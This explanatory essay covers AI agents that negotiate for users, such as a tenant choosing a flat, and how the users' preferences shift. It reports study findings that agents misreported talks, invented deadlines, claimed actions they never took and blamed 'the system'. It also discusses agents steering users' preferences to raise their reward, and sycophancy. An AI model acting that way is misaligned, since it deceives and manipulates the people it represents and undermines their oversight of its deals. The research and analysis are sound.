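After two offers, the tenant would rather stay put than take any of the flats. If the agent had offered only the balcony flat, it would have scored 12 − 3 = 9 and the tenant could have signed happily.

The outcome depends on whether the tenant compares their present home with the landlord's offers. The table assumes they don't, so the value of staying put doesn't change. If they do, their home also starts to look worse because it has no lift, balcony or parking space. After three offers it scores 5 − 15 = −10, and the balcony flat, at 0, is still the best option. Gimpel's experiments didn't test how people value walking away, so the danger is plausible but unproven. The danger also has to be weighed against what the agent learns from a wide search, which may be the only way to find a deal.

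Only proposals that reach a person can have this effect. The agent that Renting and colleagues built searches the packages with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters candidate packages and keeps the best. It can examine thousands without showing them to anyone, so no one becomes attached to a feature such as a balcony. Two agents that bargain with each other might be able to search just as widely if they don't show the offers to the people they represent.

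### Users who never see the offers

A tenant who delegates everything avoids several influences on people who bargain for themselves. They don't choose or argue for the offers, so they have less reason to talk themselves into liking them. In the experiment with unseen holiday destinations, people's ratings didn't change when a computer chose for them. The tenant also doesn't hear the landlord's opening demand, and can't feel the loss of a lift they never knew was on offer.

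Few people would sign a lease on those terms, however. They would want to hear how the talks were going and approve the final deal, and each message could influence their preferences. Reading "The landlord has offered a lift" may attach a tenant to the lift nearly as much as getting the offer directly. When the agent asks for approval, the tenant may still discount the package because it comes from the landlord. The interview at the start can influence preferences too, since people may work out some of them only when asked.

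Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied what changes when the user stays involved. In their test framework, PRESENT, two agents built on the same language model bargain over things like the price of a bicycle or how to divide camping supplies. In one condition, an agent reads its user's preferences in its instructions and works alone. In the other, it has to ask a simulated user about them. This user gives advice at the start, answers questions during the talks and approves or rejects the deal, but hears about the other side's offers only through the agent.

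The main comparison covered 11,200 runs across seven games and eight models. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but they misled or pressured the user in 14.3% of runs. Mostly they misreported the talks or left out an important alternative. Sometimes they said they had done something they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One told its user it would close the deal unless it heard otherwise within two minutes, though the game had no such time limit.

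Pan and colleagues also tested users who took less part:

| User's role | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |
| Gives only a stock reply, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Advises at the start, then gives stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

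The extra money therefore depends on what the user says, while much of the misconduct appears even if the user says nothing of substance. Presumably the simulated users encouraged the agents to bargain harder, which would fit the smaller concessions that agents with a user made in six of the seven games. Better information about the users' preferences doesn't explain the gain, since agents without a user already had all of that information. In a further test on four of the models, agents that had both the written preferences and a user gained about as much as those with only the user.

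Results varied widely around the average. Payouts rose by 35.8% in a simple sale but barely changed in the two games in which people divided several kinds of goods and valued them differently. Those two games are the most like the tenant's negotiation, because a good deal depends on finding the right trade as well as on holding firm. Misconduct varied even more, from 1.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. These percentages are approximate, because another language model counted the cases. When checked against one researcher's labels for 20 transcripts, it scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

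When users rely on their agent's reports, misreporting defeats much of the purpose of shielding them from the other side's offers. The landlord can't anchor a tenant who never hears the first demand, but the tenant's own agent can, by reporting an offer of 48 as 52 or saying that the landlord won't move. When Pan and colleagues removed the step in which users approve the deal, the rate of misconduct towards users fell from 13.4% to 4.3% in the four-model test. Much of the misconduct evidently happens while the user is deciding what the package is worth. Letting users read the full exchange between the agents didn't reduce misconduct, and with real people it would also expose them to every offer.

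The agents also sometimes overstated how firm their users' preferences were. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs with a user, compared with 2.9% without one. Pan and colleagues consider this a possible bargaining tactic rather than misconduct, but it hardly affected payouts. An agent that does this could turn down a compromise its user would have accepted, even if the user's valuations never changed.

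### Simulated users with fixed preferences

PRESENT can't show whether offers change what users want, because it instructs its simulated users not to change. Their prompt gives them a utility function and requires them to follow it, invent no new limits, and judge the final package by its original numbers. Even in the version where the user reads every offer, a user who became attached to one would be disobeying the prompt. The 13.7% is also calculated with the original function, so it doesn't measure whether a real person whose valuations had changed would be happier with the result.

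However, the simulated users are not perfectly consistent. In one transcript from the camping game, the model playing a user wrote in its private notes that it should accept a deal worth 16 points, then rejected it. An agent learning from that choice might infer that the user's preferences differed from the stated ones. But the language model was behaving erratically, and nothing suggests that people's preferences shift in a similar way.

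Other benchmarks leave even less room for users' preferences to change. According to Pan and colleagues, agents in most negotiation benchmarks bargain for themselves. Where agents represent someone, as in SocialReasoning-Bench (2026), SovereignNegotiation-Bench (2026) and a 2025 benchmark of consumer purchases, the user is only a description that the agent receives before the talks. In PrincipalBench (2026), which supplied three of the games for PRESENT, users can speak to the agent only before the task begins, if at all. An agent that ignored every change of mind would score no worse on these tests.

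Pan and colleagues call for studies with human users. Such a study could test whether delegation shields people from the influence of offers. Agents would bargain for tenants, with each tenant randomly assigned to read every offer, the agent's summaries or only the final deal. The tenants would privately rank the same flats before and after the talks. If offers change valuations, rankings should change most among tenants who read every offer. The change among those who read summaries would show how much of the effect an agent passes on when it reports to its user.

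## Which valuation an agent should serve when the user's changes

An agent that noticed every change in its user's preferences would still have to decide which preferences to act on. Take the tenant who values a balcony at 12 points and a lift at 10, and is choosing between two otherwise equal flats, one with a balcony and one with a lift. People tend to like a proposal more once they have made it. Suppose the agent gets the tenant to propose the lift flat, perhaps by asking them to write to the landlord about it, and the tenant comes to value the lift at 13 while the balcony stays at 12. An agent that serves the original valuation will go for the balcony flat. One that tries to maximise the tenant's satisfaction at the end will steer them to the lift flat, for 13 points instead of 12. The tenant will then be happy, and nobody will have lied, but they will have the flat they originally wanted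 less.

The example assumes that proposing the balcony flat wouldn't raise its value in the same way. If proposing either flat added 3 points, the agent would do better to have the tenant propose the balcony flat, which would then be worth 15. Steering towards the lift flat would be worthwhile only if the balcony flat were harder to get. Suppose that no deal is worth zero, and that the landlord would certainly agree to the lift flat but would agree to the balcony flat with probability 0.85. The balcony flat is then still the better choice by the original valuations, at 10.2 against 10, but the lift flat is better by the raised ones, at 13 against 12.75. In this version the two aims conflict only when the probability is between about 0.83 and 0.87, so the incentive to steer depends a lot on whether the effect is stronger for some deals than for others.

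### Before, during or after the deal

The main advantage of the valuation from before the talks is that the landlord has had no chance to influence it, and the agent has had little. The tenant can also hold the agent to it. But if the tenant injures a knee during the talks and can no longer manage the stairs, an agent that keeps pursuing the balcony flat because of last month's answers is acting on a valuation that no longer fits the tenant's circumstances.

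By the time the tenant accepts a deal, they have seen both flats and heard the landlord's terms, and they are the one who has to sign. It would be presumptuous for an agent to overrule them by citing an old questionnaire. But the agent has been talking to them throughout, and if it has spent the last hour praising the lift, their valuation is partly a result of its persuasion.

After a year in the flat, the tenant knows how often they sat on the balcony and what the stairs were like. But people also get used to things, and a tenant in a dark flat may stop minding the lack of light because they have given up reading at home. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its training rewards her future satisfaction,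 so it soothes her worries about her health until she regularly eats badly and is truly content. She ends up approving of something she might have found horrifying at the start.

The remaining candidate is what the tenant would want if they knew the facts and thought about them calmly. This deals with the knee, the last-minute praise and probably the dark flat, but nobody can observe it. If the tenant says "balcony" and the agent calculates that on reflection they would say "lift", the tenant can't prove the agent wrong. Careful reflection may not give a single answer either, since the tenant may favour the balcony when thinking it over on a sunny Sunday and the lift after carrying a suitcase upstairs.

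### If the shift fades in a month

If the points count for each month of a one-year lease, the balcony flat gives 12 × 12 = 144. The lift flat gives 12 × 13 = 156 if the tenant's new liking for the lift lasts all year, but 13 + 11 × 10 = 123 if it fades after a month. Steering the tenant raises the total only if the new liking lasts more than eight months.

An agent scored by a survey on signing day would still steer the tenant, because the survey would record 13 and not cover the other eleven months. An agent that stays in touch with the tenant could also renew the shift, for example by getting them to recommend the lift to friends.

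The change is quite likely to fade, judging by the students whose ratings of two jobs had returned to their starting level a week after they chose between them. Conversations with AI can have similarly brief effects. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were prompted not to recommend anything. Others read a fixed set of considerations written by the same models. Compared with the readers, those who talked with a model moved towards personal values such as achievement and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero.

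These were broad values, and nobody was bargaining. Still, the result suggests that an agent can shift what its user cares about without trying to, and that right after a conversation with it may be a bad time to sign a lease.

### Rewards that depend on a changing person

Carroll and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

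$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

Here $S$ contains the states of the world, $A$ the agent's possible actions, and $\Theta$ the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects their judgments, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. The rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the rating that a person in state $\theta$ would give to a step, even if they are in a different state when it happens. The original tenant would rate a month in the lift flat 10, and the steered tenant would rate it 13.

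If no plan is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have, the choice of plan can't be settled by mathematics alone, and someone has to decide which function's rating counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. In the table's example, two deals are available: the agent can get the balcony flat without steering the tenant, or steer the tenant once and get the lift flat. The tenant's valuations wouldn't change without steering.

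| Objective | Rating that counts | If the shift lasts | If it fades in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The tenant's at each moment | Lift | Balcony |
| Final | The tenant's at the end | Lift | Balcony |
| Initial | The tenant's at the start | Balcony | Balcony |
| Natural shifts | What the tenant's would have been without the agent | Balcony | Balcony |
| Constrained real-time | The tenant's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Balcony | Balcony |
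| Myopic | The tenant's now, for the next step only | Balcony | Balcony |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | All that the tenant could come to have | Either | Either |

The real-time objective rewards influence when a changed person would be easier to please. In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees gives a reward of -100. It also turns him into a believer, and each one after that gives 100. Leaving him alone gives 10 a step. Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20 and converting him totals 0, but over three, the totals are 30 and 100. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them, an agent that looks far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average reward can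 be higher after it than it could ever be without it. For example, if steering annoyed the tenant enough to lose 10 points, a lasting shift would start to yield a net gain in the eleventh month.

The final objective gives the agent even more freedom, because Bob's original dislike no longer counts at all. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a response after it has affected them. They suggest this could help explain why chatbots flatter people.

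Serving the initial valuation also has problems, though it looks safer. If Bob starts out as a believer, the agent will work to keep him one. Serving the initial valuation can also reward the agent for changing someone, as in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates it.

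Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent influence either. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and an agent would foresee that loss only by looking further ahead. Banning influence altogether is also impractical. Accepting a deal seems to make people like it more, so a literal ban might stop the agent from bringing the tenant any deal. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, their constrained objective allowed the agent only to do nothing.

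Their proposal, ParetoUD, requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing by every valuation the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it excludes any plan if another is better by at least one valuation and no worse by the others. Suppose staying in the present home is worth 5 points by both of the tenant's possible valuations. The balcony flat is worth 12 by both, and the lift flat is worth 10 by the original valuation and 13 by the new one. Both flats pass and neither excludes the other, so the agent may steer the tenant toward the lift flat. If staying were worth 11, the lift flat would fail by the original valuation, and the agent could not steer the tenant toward it. The protection against steering therefore depends on how well off the tenant would be without the agent, and is weakest for tenants who badly need to move.

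Carroll and colleagues show that no formula of this kind can settle the matter alone. They retell Bob's story with the same numbers, but now Diana is slumped on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad it nudged her and wants it to do so again. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet most people would probably want the agent to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want it to nudge Diana.

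### Limits on how far an agent may go

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In the tenant's case it has the opposite fault, because it permits the steering. Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences unavoidable and often harmless, and propose that a system should improve people's well-being within limits on how it changes them.

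One limit concerns conflict between a person's own layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. If $D_t$ measures that conflict at time $t$, the agent has to keep the total within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_t\le\varepsilon$$

The factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count for less. Suppose the tenant wants a balcony for the summer but also cares about having their mother to stay, and she can't climb stairs. This limit could favour the lift flat, even though the tenant's first answers gave the balcony more points.

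Another limit requires that the person would endorse what happened when looking back at the end. A tenant whose shift lasted would endorse the flat with the lift, so this test has the same weakness as the final objective. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. That would address the steering directly, but someone has to decide whether 3 points is too many.

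*RLHS* (2025) takes a more technical approach, in which someone rates a chatbot's advice only after a model has simulated what happens when the user acts on it. This should discourage false promises, since an agent that called the balcony quiet would get a lower rating once the simulated tenant heard the motorway. It does less to discourage steering the user's preferences, because a simulated tenant whose tastes had changed would report being happy with the lift.

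Asking people to judge something again later can change their judgment. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed people's views of chatbot answers for two weeks, and one participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

### Weighing the selves, or leaving them to choose

Philosophers met this problem in decisions such as whether to become a parent, which can change what a person values. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, proposes that people treat themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. On this view, a good choice maximises a weighted average of what those selves want. If the tenant's original valuation has weight $w$ and the steered one has the rest, the lift is worth

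$$10w+13(1-w)=13-3w$$

This exceeds the balcony flat's 12 only if $w$ is below one third. A tenant who gives the two selves equal weight should take the balcony flat, since the lift flat scores 11.5.

But it isn't obvious that the steered self should get any weight. If the agent gets the balcony flat, the user never comes to value the lift at 13, and so doesn't miss it. A future parent's values should count partly because the parent will have to live with the decision, whereas here the agent creates the self whose approval it then uses to justify its choice.

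Pettigrew discusses this difficulty in work on nudges, which are attempts to influence a choice without forbidding any option. A familiar test asks people afterwards whether the nudge was good for them. Pettigrew takes up L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that this test misleads if people approve only because the nudge changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, his stricter test requires people to approve both before and after, judging by their weighted averages. For the steering to pass, the tenant would have to give their present tastes less than a third of the weight even before it began. ParetoUD generalises this test but compares the agent's plan with having no agent. The steering passes on that comparison, but it fails when compared with the balcony flat, which the agent could also have obtained.

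Economists have tried to judge welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences is right. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, say roughly that a person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available. The tenant picks the balcony flat before the steering and the lift flat after it, so they don't unambiguously choose either over the other. If they would always take either flat over a third with no balcony or lift, the agent at least knows to avoid the third. Bernheim later defended basing welfare on choices, arguing that inferring people's underlying aims or measuring their well-being raises serious conceptual difficulties.

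Because the criterion never overrules a choice, an agent can weaken it by leading the user to make contradictory choices. The balcony flat was unambiguously better before the agent steered the user, but not afterward. Bernheim and Rangel allow for principled refinements, and an obvious one would be to discard choices that the agent had manipulated, though this requires a definition of manipulation.

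In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) argues that opportunity and responsibility have moral value even when people's preferences are incoherent. An agent that followed this view would try to get the tenant offers of both flats and let them choose, without ranking the flats itself. This is attractive because the agent doesn't need to know which flat the tenant truly prefers, but a landlord may refuse to keep two flats open, and bargaining for one can mean giving up the other.

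The criterion also provides little basis for objecting to steering, since the steered tenant can still choose the balcony. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it makes too little use of what psychologists know. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says that people should have options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse, and keep the ability to revise their aims, an ability that an AI delegate could gradually narrow while following their instructions.

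Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the target of alignment. They accept rating options with a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For an assistant that helps someone over a long period, they propose judging it by the standard of a good assistant, which society would have to work out. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants, helps them make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and lets their values grow without manipulating them.

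By this standard, the agent should tell the tenant that the flats are close and explain how they differ. Getting the tenant to propose the lift flat in order to raise its score would be bad assistance, whichever valuation prevails. The standard clearly rules out deliberate steering, but it offers less guidance when the agent can't reach the tenant and must make the last bid before a deadline, which still requires a number for the lift.

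### When the tenant has learned something

An agent should use the user's new valuation when it reflects better information. The tenant might hear that the balcony overlooks a motorway, or spend a weekend in a friend's building and discover how much they like not carrying shopping upstairs. Their original 10 points for a lift was a forecast of how much they would value it, and now they have better evidence.

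Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe serving people's informed preferences as a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned or thought more. It doesn't help when tastes drift or when people adapt to bad conditions, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that even when beliefs change, designers have to make the agent judge outcomes by correct beliefs. Otherwise the agent could raise the tenant's satisfaction by deceiving them.

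How a valuation changed can help an agent decide whether to serve the new one. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince people for a given purpose, with changes of view that preserve a person's autonomy, such as looking outside and concluding that it is raining. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which sets out a scheme for classifying chatbot conversations, counts it as a distortion if a user adopts a chatbot's confident moral verdict without examining it critically. For the tenant, a useful test is whether proposing the balcony flat instead would have raised its value just as much. If so, the lift's extra 3 points came from the act of proposing and not from anything the tenant learned about lifts. News about a motorway, by contrast, would lower the balcony's value whichever flat the tenant had proposed.

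An agent that sees only choices can't apply this test, and some changes have no good reason behind them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, including six pairs that appeared in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to settle on simpler rules, while others became less predictable. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views and ignore those due to tiredness or lapses of attention, but that it can't distinguish them from choices alone. These answers changed even though nobody was trying to influence them, so an agent should expect a user to sometimes switch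 between two nearly equal flats even if the agent has done nothing.

A shift can also be partly due to learning. Suppose the tenant realised while writing to the landlord that a lift would let them keep a bicycle upstairs, which is worth 2 points to them, and the third point came from the act of proposing. An agent that counts only the learning should value the lift at 12, the same as the balcony. But the tenant has spent an evening thinking about lifts and no time thinking about balconies, and the same effort might have revealed 2 points' worth of merits in the balcony too. The agent has therefore tilted the choice by deciding what the tenant would think about, even though everything the tenant learned is true.

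## How an agent can allow for changing valuations

Whichever valuation an agent serves, it has to estimate that valuation from a few answers the user gave on different days. It can follow changes in the valuation, ask the user about them, or try to keep them small. Researchers have tested very little of this on people who were negotiating.

### Letting the weights drift

The simplest approach is to assume that the user's weights drift a little between answers. Engineers track moving targets this way with the Kalman filter, which corrects a running estimate whenever a new, noisy measurement arrives.

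Suppose the agent's estimate of what a lift is worth to the tenant has a mean of 10 points and a variance of 4. Some days pass, and the agent adds a variance of 2 for whatever may have changed. The tenant then gives an answer of 14, and answers have a noise variance of 6. The agent moves its estimate towards the answer by a share $K$, which depends on how its own uncertainty compares with the noise:

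$$K=\frac{4+2}{4+2+6}=0.5,\qquad 10+0.5\times(14-10)=12$$

An agent that assumed no drift would use 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4, and arrive at 11.6.

The two agents differ little after one answer but a lot after ten. If the lift's worth never changes, each answer makes the estimate more certain, so the next answer should count for less. Drift keeps adding uncertainty, so the weight given to each new answer doesn't shrink towards zero.

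| Answer | Share without drift | Share with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 3rd | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10th | 0.09 | 0.43 |

Suppose the tenant values a lift at 10 in ten answers, comes to like lifts more, and then values one at 14 in three answers. The agent that assumes no drift estimates the lift's value at 10.8, so it still bargains for the balcony, which is worth 12. The tracking agent estimates 13.3 and bargains for the lift.

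Tracking is less accurate when nothing changes, because the estimate keeps reacting to noise. If the lift's value stays at 10, the tracking agent's estimate will typically be off by about 1.3 points, and about 6% of the time the agent will wrongly rank the lift above the balcony.

The designer therefore has to choose the drift variance carefully. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used a related filter to learn from people's choices between pairs of options, and added a variance of only 0.0001 at each step. Much larger values stopped the model from learning, and tiny ones made the calculation unstable. The paper added the variance mainly to prevent overfitting, so the figure doesn't measure how fast people change their minds.

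When the landlord offers a lift, the tenant might become attached to it or might discount it because of who offered it, and nobody can yet say which to expect from a particular tenant. An agent that tries to predict the direction of the change, for example by raising its estimate of the lift's value to the tenant after every such offer, could therefore get it wrong. It would be safer to assume only that the tenant's valuation drifts more just after an offer than in a quiet week.

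Recent tests of tracking, which come from outside negotiation, expose some weaknesses. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that tailors summaries of product reviews to a user. When a simulated user's interests gradually shifted, the system's estimates lagged because it received feedback only after each summary. A version that chose what to show partly at random recovered better than one that didn't. Similarly, an agent that mentions only balconies will be slow to notice that a tenant has started to like lifts. In bargaining, though, showing the tenant a lift to test for that liking may create it.

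*PEARL* (2026) argues that constant drift is unrealistic because preferences settle after a transition. In one of its simulations, 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. If people behave like this, an agent should allow for a lot of drift during the transition and much less afterwards. But none of the simulated users changed back, as a tenant might once an attachment had faded. *MEMOIR* (2026), a product recommender tested on Amazon reviews, assumes that a user's tastes keep moving in one direction. It ranked products better than a rival system only for the users whose tastes had changed most or least, and worse for the half in between. The paper suggests that tastes swinging back and forth may explain this result, but it hasn't tested the idea.

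An agent can't tell from one answer whether a change will last, whatever the drift variance is set to. Suppose the agent splits the lift's worth into a lasting part, with a variance of 4, and a passing part, with a variance of 2. After the answer of 14, its estimate of the total is again 12. The agent attributes 1.33 of the 2-point rise to the lasting part and 0.67 to the passing part, but only because the designer made one variance twice the other. The split would be the same whether the tenant had injured a knee or had just written an enthusiastic email about lifts. A later answer would help, but the tenant may have signed by then.

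### Asking again during the talks

To track a user's changing valuations, an agent needs answers from the user, but every question is a nuisance. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out when a question is worth asking. Their agent starts with a range of possible utilities for each deal and can ask the user for the exact figure, incurring a penalty each time.

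In their example, an agent is buying software for Alice. The supplier has proposed two deals. The first could be worth anything between 0 and 1 to her, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. A third deal is worth between 0.8 and 0.9, but the supplier would accept it with a probability of only 0.5. Having no deal is worth 0.2, and each question subtracts 0.2 from the value Alice gets.

The agent gives each deal an index $z$, at which the average gain from asking exactly pays for the question:

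$$E[\max(0,X-z)]=c$$

Here $c$ is the cost, and $X$ is the deal's uncertain value, adjusted for the chance that the supplier refuses. The indices are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.325. The agent asks first about the riskiest deal, because it has the highest index. If Alice's answer is above 0.325, the agent accepts that deal. Otherwise it asks about the third deal and proposes it.

This rule comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to a puzzle about boxes that each cost something to open and contain an unknown prize. The rule works because a prize doesn't change once someone has seen it. Baarslag and Gerding likewise assume that Alice's answer stays certain once she has given it, so the agent never has a reason to repeat a question. A designer could let an old answer become less certain over time, but Weitzman's proof would then no longer guarantee that the rule was the best one.

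Baarslag and Gerding found that their rule did better than other ways of choosing questions in computer-generated negotiations, which had no real user whose preferences could change. Asking during the talks later became a standard challenge. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes the 2020 competition, in which agents received an incomplete ranking of deals and could take a penalty to learn more while they bargained. The agents were still trying to learn a utility function that existed from the start.

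*Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, 2023) leaves even less room for change. Its agent asks its questions before the talks, such as whether the tenant would prefer the best rent without a lift or the worst rent with one. Each well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining sets of weights, whatever the answer. If the tenant says that a balcony matters more than a lift, the agent deletes every set of weights in which the lift matters more. If the tenant later gives the opposite answer, no set of weights fits both answers.

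An agent can easily allow for a switch. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance that the tenant's favourite has changed between two questions, and an 80% chance that the tenant names the current favourite. Even if the agent starts out certain that the tenant prefers the balcony, one answer of "lift" raises the probability that the tenant now prefers the lift to 31%, and a second raises it to 68%. If the agent started out equally certain but ruled out switches, that probability would stay at zero.

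Some preferences don't exist when the agent asks its first questions. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel bookings in which some of the user's wishes appear only after the agent mentions something relevant. In one example, a shopper has never heard of running shoes with carbon-fibre plates, but wants them once the agent describes a pair. In the shopping tasks, agents scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on wishes the user already had but hadn't stated, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on wishes that appeared only after the agent mentioned something relevant.

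The strongest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every wish in fewer than 30% of tasks. Newer models may well do better. It didn't reliably help to tell the agents to consider before each step whether they were unsure of the user's wishes. With this instruction, one older model asked so many questions that it often failed to finish.

*AcCoRD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains, but its travel results don't fully support this. In that domain, most models did about as badly or worse when the user wanted something unavailable and the agent had to find an acceptable substitute. The simulated users' preferences also change less than they seem to, because each user's instructions include the "new" wish from the start and say not to reveal it until the agent mentions it. The benchmark tests whether an agent can uncover a hidden wish, and it counts every triggered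 wish as one the agent should satisfy. An agent bargaining for a tenant would have to be more careful, because the landlord can trigger wishes too.

### When the question changes the answer

Asking the tenant a question may change what the tenant wants. In the student loan experiment, rating proposals in advance changed how people later reacted to them. Gimpel asked his students about the lift and the balcony only at the end, because he thought nobody could reliably elicit preferences from the same person several times. That is hard to reconcile with his advice that systems should ask users again before suggesting improvements. Still, a new answer may be a better predictor of what the user will accept than an old one, even if the question influenced it.

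Some of the risk comes from how the agent words its questions. People tend to want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. If a tracking agent first asks how much extra rent the tenant would pay for a lift, and later asks what rent cut would make up for losing one, it could record a large change where there was none. Using the same words every time avoids this, although the tenant may then just repeat a remembered figure. Asking the tenant to choose between flats at various rents would probably work better, since people's choices between bets were much steadier than the prices they put on them.

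The agent may also cause some of the changes it tracks. Suppose each question about lifts makes the tenant picture having one, which raises their valuation of a lift by half a point. After ten questions the valuation has risen by five points to 15, and an agent that tracks well will report that figure accurately. Asking about lifts and balconies equally often should make the comparison between them less distorted. A company whose agents serve thousands of tenants could also measure the effect by leaving out the repeated questions for a few randomly chosen tenants and comparing their final answers with everyone else's.

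### Gimpel's advice

Gimpel suggested several ways for negotiation software to deal with attachment, but he did not test them, and no one else seems to have done so.

The software could warn users that an offer may start to feel like something they own. The warning would take almost no effort to add, but it may not achieve much because the attachment is thought to be unconscious. A tenant who takes the warning too seriously could also dismiss a real liking for lifts.

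He also advised asking for the user's preferences again at the end of the talks before proposing an improvement. If the change is temporary, the software should instead wait a good while after the deal before proposing anything. Suppose the tenant signs for the lift flat while valuing the lift at 13 and the balcony at 12, and the landlord would be happy to swap it for the balcony flat. By the tenant's original valuations, 10 and 12, the balcony flat is an improvement of 2 points. On signing day it looks like a loss of 1, so the tenant will refuse it. A month later the tenant may accept it, if the landlord hasn't let the balcony flat in the meantime. The software has to know whether the change will fade to decide between asking now and waiting, and tracking can't reveal that.

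The remaining advice concerns the other side's preferences. An agent should avoid offering things it may later want to withdraw, and Gimpel adds that it could recommend offers that counteract attachment. For example, a landlord's agent might propose "a lift at 1,050 or a balcony at 1,000" instead of conceding a lift early and then trying to take it back. His tenancy experiment gives this some indirect support, since students who had never seen a lift in an offer asked for less in return for doing without one. But an agent that designs its offers to weaken the tenant's liking for a lift is steering the tenant's preferences without the tenant's agreement.

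### Limits, summaries and waiting periods

A tenant can write down limits before the talks, such as a maximum rent of 1,050 or no flat above the second floor without a lift. The agent then has to ask before it goes beyond them. These limits help protect the tenant from being swayed by a landlord's high opening demand or by their own agent promoting a deal too strongly. They fail if the tenant sets them badly or if circumstances change, so the tenant needs a way to revise them, preferably well before a deadline.

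Some evidence suggests that the figures people state in advance affect the prices they get. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees for less than ten minutes each, then let AI agents trade their real belongings without consulting them again. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. A single short interview can also miss relevant preferences. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would presumably have refused if asked. Anthropic states that it doesn't recommend running agents this way in the real world.

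Approval only helps if the agent reports the deal accurately. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". A simple program outside the language model should therefore store the limits and block any deal that the user hasn't approved. It could also display every offer in one format, with the flats in random order and no adjectives. These measures shouldn't leave users with worse deals, because agents that misreported the talks earned essentially no more than the others.

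Instructing a language model to be neutral probably won't keep it from shifting people's valuations. The chatbots in the study by Rahman and colleagues had instructions not to recommend anything, but people's values still shifted after talking to them. Hiding who proposed each flat would do more, but it would also remove information, since a landlord's eagerness to offer a rent freeze can be a good reason to doubt its worth. The agent could instead let the tenant rank the flats before revealing who proposed each one. No one seems to have tested whether either method keeps a negotiator's valuations steadier.

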